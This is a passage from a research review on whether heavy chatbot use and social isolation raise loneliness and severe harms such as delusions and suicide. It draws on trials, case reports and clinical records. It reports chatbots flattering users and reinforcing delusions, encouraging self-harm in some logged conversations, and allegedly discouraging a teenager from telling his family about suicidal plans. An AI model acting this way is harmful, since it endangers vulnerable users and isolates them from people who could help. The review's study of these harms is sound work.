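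Even where a loop exists, it need not spiral. Suppose that a bad month makes someone lonelier, they use a chatbot more, and the chatbot adds a little to their loneliness. If the addition is small, the extra loneliness fades as the person recovers. In the two equations above, loneliness and use keep growing only if

b × d > (1 − a) × (1 − c)

where a and c show how strongly loneliness and use persist from one survey to the next. In the Character.AI study, the persistence was 0.75 for wellbeing and 0.42 for intensity. Using those values, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.145, so if the two links were equally strong, each would have to exceed 0.38. The links between depression and dependence that Huang and colleagues found were 0.104 and 0.018, with a product of about 0.002.

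A runaway spiral looks unlikely on average. If many of Folk and Dunn's participants had been caught in one, we would expect their social use of chatbots to have risen over the year, but it did not increase significantly. A few people could still be spiraling while others lose interest. Yuan and colleagues interviewed a Replika user who had tried to put human relationships first but said, "I end up just being in bed alone", chatting with Replika.

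None of these results is specific to the heaviest or most isolated users. The models estimate an average link in which each additional unit of use counts equally, whether it takes someone from ten minutes a day to thirty or from four hours to six. Zhang and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether loneliness and support from other people change the outcome. Their sample is too small to reveal much about people who are both heavy users and isolated. The top tenth by intensity would be about 44 of the 439 people who returned, and if a quarter of those were isolated, there would be 11 to study.

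For a partial test, researchers could divide Folk and Dunn's participants by how connected they felt at the first survey, then check whether chatbot use predicted a larger increase in loneliness among the less connected. If social use was as common among the 979 people who completed every survey as in the whole sample, about 250 to 290 of them were using chatbots socially at any one time. That might be enough to detect a large difference between more and less connected users, but not to study the few who used chatbots most.

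## What experiments show when chatbot use is assigned or removed

Experiments randomly assign chatbot use, so people who were already lonely are about equally likely to end up in either group. If the groups later differ in loneliness, the cause is either the assignment or chance. This avoids the main weakness of follow-up surveys, but only for whatever the researchers assigned. If participants choose how long to talk, comparing those who talked more with those who talked less has that same weakness.

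### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The OpenAI and MIT project that tracked heavy voice users also included a randomized trial. For the trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of conversation (a set personal topic each day, a set impersonal one or anything the person liked). Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished the study and met its rules. The researchers measured loneliness, social contact and support (with the Lubben scale), emotional dependence and problematic use.

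In the abstract of its latest version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* reports that the nine conditions had no significant effects on any of the four outcomes.

A version from March 2025 had reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after adjusting for how long each person talked. That adjustment is risky because the assignment changed how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and engaging-voice users 6.2. Five minutes a day was therefore below average for the engaging-voice group but above average for the text group, so comparing people who talked for the same time means comparing less keen voice users with keener text users. Random assignment is supposed to prevent such differences between groups.

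On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely and with slightly less social contact. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

### People who chose to talk longer

Participants who used ChatGPT more than they had to did worse on all four outcomes. The table uses the March 2025 figures to compare people with the same starting score whose daily time on ChatGPT differed by one standard deviation.

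| Outcome | Difference in final score | Difference in standard deviations of the starting score |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | +0.03 | 0.04 |
| Social contact and support (0–5) | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | 0.11 |

Longer use was associated mainly with dependence and problematic use, and barely with loneliness. Phang and colleagues divided the same participants into tenths by total usage time and found the pattern clearest in the highest tenths, where social contact fell and both dependence and problematic use rose by statistically significant amounts.

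But the researchers did not assign the extra time. People who started with less social contact used ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09), though this link is too weak to explain much. The researchers also adjusted for starting scores, but they could not adjust for events during the month, such as a close friend moving away, that might have led to both longer use and less contact.

The trial includes a small randomized test of whether time spent with a chatbot is itself harmful. People assigned the engaging voice talked for almost two minutes a day longer than those assigned text, and they were especially common in the top tenth when they could also pick their own topics. If the extra minutes were harmful in themselves, the engaging-voice group should have done somewhat worse, but the latest abstract reports no such effect. However, two minutes is a small difference, and a warmer voice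 might have had benefits that offset a little harm.

In the March version, Fang and colleagues wrote that personal conversations reduced social contact among people who already had little of it. But their coefficient (−0.04) seems to mean that the reduction was among people who had started with plenty of contact, because for dependence they read a negative coefficient to mean that personal conversations lowered the scores of people who had started high. The effect is small under either reading, and it came from one of many combinations they tested.

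The trial also included almost no heavy use by everyday standards. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, less than half of what the average Character.AI user spent in October 2024. About 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot, and the trial removed anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row. The results therefore describe the first month of light use by paid participants and can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night.

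### Chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

A chatbot's manner may matter more than how long people use it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied that manner. They recruited 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British census, to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

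The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings are open to inspection. They first found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. This direction is called a steering vector. While the model wrote its replies, they added a multiple of the vector to its activity:

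new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the model was warmest and most personal, at 0 it behaved normally, and at −1 it was cold and formal. Each participant was randomly assigned one of five settings. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that higher settings made the model seem more relationship-seeking without making it much less coherent. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either could or could not remember earlier conversations.

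Participants rated relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot more engaging than cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session to 4 points in the twentieth. The relationship-seeking versions also improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did, and that advantage shrank over the month too.

Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month in every group, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had used the warmer versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Most of these effects peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and the warmest version put some people off.

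After a month, the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot had no measurable effect on average mental health. The difference in emotional health, a score combining depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics (−0.06).

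That last difference may have arisen because emotional conversations took the place of something more useful, rather than because they did harm. Kirk and colleagues also ran a parallel study in which 1,506 people talked to the chatbot only once. Compared with them, people who discussed emotions for a month were no worse off, while people who discussed politics were a little better off, though this comparison was not randomized.

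The researchers also looked for individuals who were becoming dependent, and classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That share is less alarming than it sounds because the method sorts people into four groups by whether two ratings rose or fell, so people whose answers drifted at random could easily land in this one. The comparison between randomized groups is more informative. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people exposed, or about 4 percentage points, and one for every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics.

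Everyone in this trial had the same short sessions, so these signs of attachment appeared without heavy use.

### Companion chatbots compared with other activities

Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. Replika users had a stronger desire for company after one and two weeks, but not after three.

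Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether vulnerable people were affected more. They divided the Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people, based on scores for loneliness, social health, self-esteem, neuroticism and mental health conditions. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. But with so few people, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.65 standard deviations. The study also relied on people's own judgment of whether Replika had affected them, and someone slowly withdrawing from friends may not notice.

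Replika was not especially habit-forming for these participants. Four weeks after the study, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62% for the word games. People who seek out a companion chatbot may react differently from people paid to try one.

Other experiments have found at least brief benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review, describes experiments by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger and more than watching YouTube. Feeling heard explained much of the relief. The relief returned with each session over a week of daily use but did not build up from day to day, so someone could feel better after every conversation without becoming less lonely over the week.

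De Freitas also cites a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't get one. An app designed to improve wellbeing could well have better effects than one designed to keep people talking.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of British Columbia trial that assigned first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a short journal entry. Of the 296 students who took part, only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to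 a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students with a human partner and about 2% in each of the other two groups.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal. Li suggests that Sam gave students no chance to support someone else in return, but there are simpler explanations. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a real friend or introduce the participant to other people.

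First-year students are surrounded by potential friends, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is useless to isolated people. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC Psychology that AI companions might be valuable to more isolated groups such as elderly adults. For someone who has no prospect of finding a person to text with, the relevant comparison is between the chatbot and the journal, which did equally well.

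### Two weeks without AI

Trials that give people a chatbot mostly show how it affects beginners, while taking AI away from people who already use it tests the effect of established habits. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. All of them had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for at least a month.

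Researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Because both groups had signed up to go without AI, people in the one-day comparison group were less likely to quit or change their answers out of disappointment. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services. It also checked each person's list of ChatGPT conversations, so the researchers could detect messages sent from a phone.

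The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Social support (Lubben scale) | +0.10 |
| In-person interaction | +0.18 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 |

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations, a small change that would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Emotional state, general wellbeing and time spent working did not change significantly.

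Follow-up surveys had not settled whether chatbots displace contact with people. In this experiment, people had more contact with others when they stopped using AI, and the difference in daily interactions between the groups widened as the break went on. In the 14-day group, 42% said their social lives had improved, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described a decline or mixed effects. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking ChatGPT.

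This kind of displacement can happen even when people don't treat a chatbot as a friend. For example, a person who asks ChatGPT how to fix a tap may lose a reason to call their father. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected.

The result warrants caution because participants knew how long their break was and may have expected to feel more sociable after two weeks offline. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the 14-day group (14%), although the results were similar when Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this. About a fifth of those who finished in the 14-day group broke the rules at some point, which probably reduced the measured effect.

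The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after the break, people in the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the others (−0.43 standard deviations). But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not clearly differ between the two groups. Some may have cut back on other AI services, which those records don't cover. Or people may have given answers that seemed to fit a successful break, in which case their answers about loneliness could also be too favorable.

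### Whether the heaviest users gained most from the break

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that giving up AI reduced loneliness most among the heaviest users, as it should have if AI use made only them lonelier. The effect on loneliness barely varied with the daily time people had reported spending on AI before the study (0.002, p = 0.97).

A rough calculation suggests that the heaviest tenth of users did not account for the whole average reduction in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations. If they had, their loneliness would have fallen by a full standard deviation while everyone else's stayed the same, and the benefit would have grown by about 0.18 for each standard deviation of daily time. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.09 either way, so a gradient that steep is unlikely.

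A smaller gradient is still possible. Errors in self-reported time could halve the expected gradient from 0.18 to 0.09, which is at the edge of what the study could exclude. The true effect could also be −0.19 for fairly heavy users and −0.01 for fairly light ones. The result is evidence against a harm found only among the heaviest users, but it doesn't show that chatbot use affects heavy and light users equally.

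How long people had used ChatGPT did seem to matter. Loneliness fell by an additional 0.109 for each standard deviation of account age (p = 0.02). At face value, people with fairly old accounts became less lonely by about 0.21 standard deviations, while those with fairly new ones hardly changed. Perhaps years of use replace the habit of asking other people. If so, limiting daily minutes would target the wrong thing. But early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways, and the estimates for account age and daily time are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance.

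Neither analysis examined isolation. Zhao and colleagues gave everyone the Lubben scale before the break, so they could still check whether isolated participants benefited more or less than others. The displacement account predicts that isolated participants would benefit only if they have someone to turn to. The social compensation account predicts that some of them would become lonelier without AI.

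The study also probably missed the people of most concern. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who depends on a chatbot for emotional stability might refuse. The study measured ordinary loneliness, so it provides no evidence about psychosis or suicide. Chatbots could have a slight effect on many users and a severe effect on a few.

A slight effect across all users could account for much of the loneliness that AI causes. Suppose 20% of users count as lonely and loneliness scores follow a bell curve. If giving up AI lowered everyone's score by 0.10 standard deviations, the lonely share would fall to about 17.3%, or 27 fewer lonely people per 1,000 users. If it instead lowered scores by 0.4 standard deviations in only 5% of users, there would be about 5 fewer lonely people per 1,000, or about 8 if half of that 5% had been lonely to begin with.

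### How an average can hide harm to a few

The near-zero averages from these trials don't show that chatbots are safe for everyone. Suppose that a chatbot worsens emotional health by 0.4 standard deviations in 5% of participants and does nothing to the rest. The average changes by only

0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.02 standard deviations

The confidence interval for emotional health in Kirk and colleagues' trial ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so an average change of −0.02 is consistent with the result. The average would fall to the lower limit if 5% of participants were a full standard deviation worse off and the rest were unaffected. Small benefits could also hide harm to that 5%. If the harm lowered the average by 0.02, a gain of about 0.02 among the other 95% would bring it back to zero.

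A larger general trial is an inefficient solution. The usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups is

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

To detect an average difference of 0.02, a trial needs 39,200 people per group, or 78,400 in total. Measuring people before and after would reduce that number, but it would probably still be in the tens of thousands. If researchers could recruit only the 5% who are affected, the difference would be 0.4, and they would need 98 people per group, or 196 in total. The general trial has to be 400 times larger because the effect is 20 times smaller and the required number of people rises with the square of that ratio.

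The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from smaller trials. Guingrich and Graziano's Replika group ended with 78 people, and 5% of 78 is about four.

### A trial of heavy, isolated users

A direct test would recruit only heavy users. Researchers could define them in advance as the top 5% by time spent in personal conversation over a month, using platform records rather than participants' recall. Half would be isolated, with a Lubben score of 12 or lower, and half would not. Within each half, researchers would randomly assign participants either to cut back to an ordinary level of use for three months or to continue as before.

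The two comparisons would show whether cutting back helps isolated heavy users and whether it helps other heavy users. Subtracting one effect from the other gives the extra joint harm on the additive scale:

(isolated, carrying on − isolated, cutting back) − (not isolated, carrying on − not isolated, cutting back)

If the result is above zero for loneliness, heavy use does more damage to isolated people than to others. If it is near zero but both groups improve after cutting back, heavy use harms people whether or not they are isolated. If isolated people get worse after cutting back, the chatbot was helping them.

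To detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between the two effects, the trial would need about 196 people in each of the four groups, or 784 people, plus extra for dropouts. Recruitment would be the main difficulty. If a quarter of heavy users are isolated, 1.25% of all users qualify for the isolated half of the trial, and finding 392 of them means screening about 31,000 people. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people for their whole study, which would yield about 100 isolated heavy users. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find enough in a day if it asked them about their social lives and got their consent.

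Suddenly removing a chatbot from someone who relies on it could cause distress, so participants in such a trial should cut back gradually, and researchers should check on them often and let them drop out. A trial of this size would have too few suicide attempts or other rare events to compare between groups. Researchers could also add a third group that texts a human partner every day, as the students in British Columbia did, while cutting back on the chatbot. This would test whether isolated users do better when human contact replaces the chatbot than when they only cut back.

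## What case reports and clinical records show about severe harm

No chatbot trial has been large enough to compare rates of psychosis or suicide, so the evidence on the most severe harms comes from people who have already suffered them. Journalists, clinicians and researchers have collected cases of users who developed delusions, harmed themselves, or lost jobs and relationships. Many of these people were heavy users, but in most cases it is unclear whether they were isolated before the crisis began.

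The media often call the chatbot cases "AI psychosis", but *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that this is not a recognized diagnosis. Most involve delusions (beliefs held firmly despite evidence against them) without the hallucinations or disordered thought that psychosis can also include. There has been little research on these cases. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, of which 36 concerned dependence on AI and only seven concerned AI psychosis.

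### Where the cases come from

The best-known collection of cases comes from a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* gathered 71 news articles about 36 cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 survey reports, some from the people affected and some second-hand.

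In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined chat logs from 19 people, obtained through a survey for volunteers, a support organization and referrals from journalists. They kept only logs that showed signs of delusion.

The main clinical evidence is Danish. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. The search covered about 10.7 million notes written between September 2022 and June 2025, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. The researchers judged that a chatbot might have harmed 38 of these patients. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5).

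| Collection | People or reports | Information on use | Information on isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Nearly 50 | "Many hours a day", but no figure for each person | No figures |
| *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* | 36 | Intensity as described in the news | Loneliness among several vulnerabilities |
| *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* | 185 | Intensive use in 22.7% | Isolation as an outcome in 56.8% |
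| Moore and colleagues | 19 | Number of messages | Messages about feeling isolated |
| Østergaard's group | 38 | No figures | No figures |

The collections overlap. Some people who gave Moore and colleagues their logs had already appeared in prominent news stories, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

### How heavily these people used chatbots

Most news accounts describe heavy use. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which summarizes the 36 media cases, describes daily use, use for several hours a day, or an emotionally dependent relationship. But the time from exposure to crisis ranged from less than 48 hours to months, so some people may have been in trouble before they formed a habit.

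The chat logs contain 391,562 messages between the 19 people and their chatbots. Individual totals ranged from 125 to 121,415, and two people's logs contained almost half of the messages. For the 11 people whose logs had dates, the median was about 57 messages a day (total messages divided by days covered). If half of those came from the chatbot, the median person sent about 28 a day. ChatGPT's weekly users sent an average of about 3.6 a day in 2025 (2.5 billion daily messages divided by 700 million weekly users).

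The median participant was therefore well above average, but the lightest user of the 11 sent only about three messages a day. These averages can hide bursts of use, since someone might write all day for a month and hardly at all for the next year. Five other people supplied only one conversation each, which is little evidence of their total use.

Only 42 of the 185 survey reports mentioned intensive use. The others may have left it out, so this doesn't show that most of those people were light users.

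Heavy use is also partly built into the way researchers define these cases. *An Echo Chamber of One* defines AI-associated psychosis as psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in association with intensive or prolonged chatbot use. Anyone who collects cases by that definition will find many heavy users, whatever the true risk of lighter use.

Heavy use can also be a symptom. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which compiles cases from journalism, medical reports and legal filings, describes a 30-year-old on the autism spectrum with no previous psychiatric incidents who developed grandiose delusions. The account includes severe sleep deprivation and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. Mania typically makes people sleep less and talk more, so a burst of messages like that could be an effect of the illness. It could also make the illness worse, because a chatbot, unlike a friend, is available all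 night.

Other cases have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* also includes a 41-year-old man who became delusional after prolonged use of AI at work. He had a history of drug-induced psychosis, was taking anabolic or hormone supplements and had slept very little. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot had reinforced their patient's beliefs but was not the primary cause of the psychosis.

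### Isolation before and after the crisis

Many participants seem to have felt alone, judging by their chat logs. Moore and colleagues used a language model to flag messages in which people said they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off, and 16 of the 19 participants had at least five such messages. Five is a low threshold for someone who wrote thousands of messages, and on average only 1.6% of a person's messages were flagged.

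This category is closer to loneliness than to social isolation. One of the researchers' examples is a complaint that no one, including doctors, is listening, which a person with a large family could also make. Fifteen of the 19 people also mentioned their own mental health condition, sometimes self-diagnosed, at least five times, so isolation was not the only plausible source of risk.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* treats isolation as an outcome, along with relationship breakdown (33.0% of reports) and job loss (16.8%). Isolation that begins after a crisis can't have helped to cause it. The people who lost relationships or jobs had them beforehand, so at least some were not isolated when the trouble started. Intensive use is mentioned in 42 of the 185 reports, so at most 42 could include both intensive use and isolation.

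The isolation figure also depends heavily on who describes the case. First-hand and second-hand reports differed by 53.9 percentage points, so at most 46% of one kind mentioned isolation and at least 57% of the other did. A heavy user and a relative they have lost touch with may describe the same situation very differently.

Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about how their crises developed. Participants often started with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or intensive work on a grand theory. Some then lost sleep or money and strained their relationships. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* likewise describes risk that builds over days or weeks, and says compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from people sometimes precede the crisis. If so, a well-connected person could become isolated within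 weeks, and a questionnaire about friends at sign-up would miss it.

Some families blame the chatbot for the withdrawal itself. Seven lawsuits against OpenAI concern four people who died by suicide and three who had life-threatening delusions after prolonged conversations with ChatGPT. *ChatGPT told them they were special* reports the allegation that the chatbot encouraged users to distrust the people close to them. These are one side's claims in litigation. If they are true, using ChatGPT contributed to the users' isolation.

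Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. He died the following month, and his parents sued OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. Adam had a family he could have told, so counting his relatives would not have revealed the danger.

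There is still good reason to think that isolation adds to the risk. Moore and colleagues note that mild delusional experiences occur in the general population and can become clinically significant when reinforced by factors such as social isolation. A chatbot that agrees with a strange idea may do less damage if a friend questions the idea. For someone without such a friend, heavy use and isolation could do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. None of the collections compares isolated and connected users closely enough to test this.

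Personal vulnerability may matter more than heavy use or isolation. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5–15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to a chatbot's constant validation. Many of them presumably have friends and use chatbots only moderately. The Danish records also include harms that don't require long hours or isolation. A patient with an eating disorder, for example, could use a chatbot to count calories for a few minutes a day.

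### Why long conversations may be more dangerous

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

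A likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Early on, little in the text conflicts with its safety training. Hundreds of messages later, the text may contain a long record of the chatbot agreeing with the user or playing a character, and the most likely continuation follows that pattern. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models' answers to a moral dilemma changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

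Long conversations would produce more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each reply has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply is about 1% over 10 replies and 63% over 1,000. The 63% is the same whether the 1,000 replies come in one conversation or in ten conversations of 100. But if the chance per reply rises to 1% after the first 100 replies in a conversation, ten conversations of 100 would contain one harmful reply on average, while a single conversation of 1,000 would contain about nine.

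If safeguards weaken in long conversations, conversation length is a separate risk factor from total use. A person who asks 50 short questions a day might face less danger than someone who rarely uses a chatbot but spends one sleepless weekend in a single conversation. Ten of the 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages, although the median conversation had 14.

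Moore and colleagues also tested what kinds of message came before long stretches of conversation. For each kind, they fitted the model

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message is of that kind, 0 if not) + β₂ × position in the conversation

The remaining conversation was more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative position. The model compares messages from different people and conversations, so the romantic messages may not have kept people talking. The same result would appear if people who liked romantic role-play also tended to have longer conversations for other reasons.

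Safeguards sometimes failed in the logged conversations. Participants expressed suicidal thoughts or thoughts of self-harm in 69 messages. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to outside help in about 56% of cases, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The analysis does not show whether safeguards weakened over time, because only three people expressed such thoughts in five or more messages and it does not separate the early and late parts of a conversation.

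A chatbot can also be dangerous from the first message if its makers train it to please. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it flattered users excessively. The company found that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the March version it restored was also sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and praise the user. If crises became more common after those updates, the change in the chatbot would explain the rise better than users' social lives, which are unlikely to have changed so quickly. The reported cases can't establish such a rise, because ChatGPT's audience was growing and journalists had begun to look for crises.

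OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025 and updated GPT-5 in October. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford lab tested the new model that month, told The New York Times that it was better at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. OpenAI said it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in GPT-5 conversations, but they had too few of these conversations to tell whether it was safer than GPT-4o, which appeared in 81% of the chats they studied. The published cases are therefore mainly evidence about a model that most people no longer use.

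### Why a collection of cases cannot give a risk

To calculate a risk, researchers need to know how many people were exposed as well as how many came to harm. Suppose that 40% of all crises happened to heavy, isolated users. Their risk relative to everyone else's would be

(s / g) ÷ [(1 − s) / (1 − g)]

where s is their share of the crises and g is their share of all users. If they make up 2% of users, their risk is about 33 times that of others. If they make up 20%, it is 2.7 times, and if they make up 40%, there is no difference. The case collections don't supply s, because they lack information on isolation before the crisis, and they contain nothing about g.

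Dividing the newspaper's 50 cases by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users gives one in 16 million, which isn't a useful estimate of how common these crises are. OpenAI's own estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is about 11,000 times higher. The two figures measure different things, but such a wide gap suggests that reporters never hear about most crises.

Known cases are not a random sample, and isolated people may be underrepresented in them. Relatives often contact journalists, file lawsuits or describe a case second-hand, and someone with no close relatives has nobody to do so. Suppose that 100 people have a crisis and half of them are isolated. If 60% of the connected people's cases become known but only 20% of the isolated people's do, the known cases will include 30 connected people and 10 isolated ones. Isolation would appear in 25% of known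 cases instead of the true 50%. Heavy use is probably overrepresented, since a conversation of 5,000 messages makes a more striking story than one of 20.

The Danish study has a denominator, but it is the number of psychiatric patients, not chatbot users. The 38 patients are about one in 1,400 of those whose records the group searched. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the true figure could be much higher. The 38 are also 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but that share could be too high because clinicians are more likely to write about a chatbot that seems to be causing problems. Østergaard's group warns that its results are neither an incidence rate nor evidence of cause. The search also found 32 patients who appeared to use chatbots constructively, some of them for company when lonely.

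### Whether heavy use can be an addiction

Some researchers think heavy use can become an addiction. That would be a reason to treat some heavy users as a distinct group even if they have plenty of friends. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) propose that intensive chatbot use can work like a behavioral addiction and interact with a person's existing vulnerability to psychosis. Their viewpoint article draws on early clinical observations and does not test the idea.

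In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments, from 14 forums, in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers attribute the appeal to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They sorted 224 of the entries into three types of addiction.

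| Type | What draws people in | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | Fictional worlds and characters | 125 |
| Pseudosocial companion | A bond with the chatbot as friend, partner or therapist | 86 |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | Seeking information and exploring ideas | 13 |

Only the companion type centers on loneliness, and it accounts for 38% of the classified entries. Lonely people may also appear in the other two types, because the categories overlap and the researchers gave each entry only one main type. But many of the role-players, in 22 entries, instead described a history of maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. One said this had long been a problem and that Character.AI had made it far more intense.

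Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behavior, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, 23% described failed attempts to cut down, and 19% described distress when not using chatbots. These symptoms match parts of a standard account of behavioral addiction by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Of the six components in his account, the only one missing from Shen and colleagues' list of symptoms is tolerance, the need for more and more of an activity to get the same effect.

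Shen and colleagues acknowledge that critics who reviewed earlier work question whether chatbot addiction exists, because they see too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Shen and colleagues use the Reddit accounts partly to respond to that criticism.

The accounts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop and that their schoolwork, sleep or relationships suffer, but weaker evidence of a distinct disorder. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so they were bound to find people who already saw their use that way. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, found that trouble with self-regulation was the most common theme in posts from two forums, but one of them was r/ChatbotAddiction, which probably attracts people who already think they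 have a problem.

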